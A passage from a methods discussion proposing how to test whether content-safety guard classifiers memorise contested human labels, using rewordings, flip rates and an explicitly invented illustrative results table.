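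A fair test would compare texts at the same distance from the threshold. It could reuse the design proposed for the Wikipedia comments, in which three votes set each hard label, the other votes measure disagreement, and each training run leaves out a random 30% of the chosen texts.

People should write the rewordings, perhaps ten per text, and a new panel should confirm that opinion about them hasn't changed. The researcher would record the share of rewordings that cross the threshold, since that share doesn't grow with the number of rewordings. Finally, they would compare contested and agreed texts with similar log-odds for the original wording. Here are invented results for texts that all score about 0.9 for their recorded label:

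| | Guards trained on the text | Guards not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Contested texts | 20% flip | 8% flip |
| Agreed texts | 6% flip | 5% flip |

In this example, the flip rate is 12 percentage points higher for contested texts that were in the training data than for those that were not, but only one point higher for agreed texts. Guards that store contested labels for one exact wording would produce this pattern. If all four rates were about equal, distance from the threshold would be enough to explain the flips.

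Matching by score can make the comparison unfair because training on a text changes its score. The texts that score 0.9 with training may be different kinds of text from those that score 0.9 without it. The researcher should therefore also compare the two sets of guards on all the chosen texts, without matching, because random assignment makes that comparison fair.

A low flip rate doesn't rule out memorization, because a guard may apply a memorized label to every rewording of a text. Its decisions would then be stable but might all follow the accidental majority of a three-person panel. Researchers can test for this by checking whether training on a text moves the scores of its rewordings toward the recorded label, especially when most of the remaining votes favour the other label.
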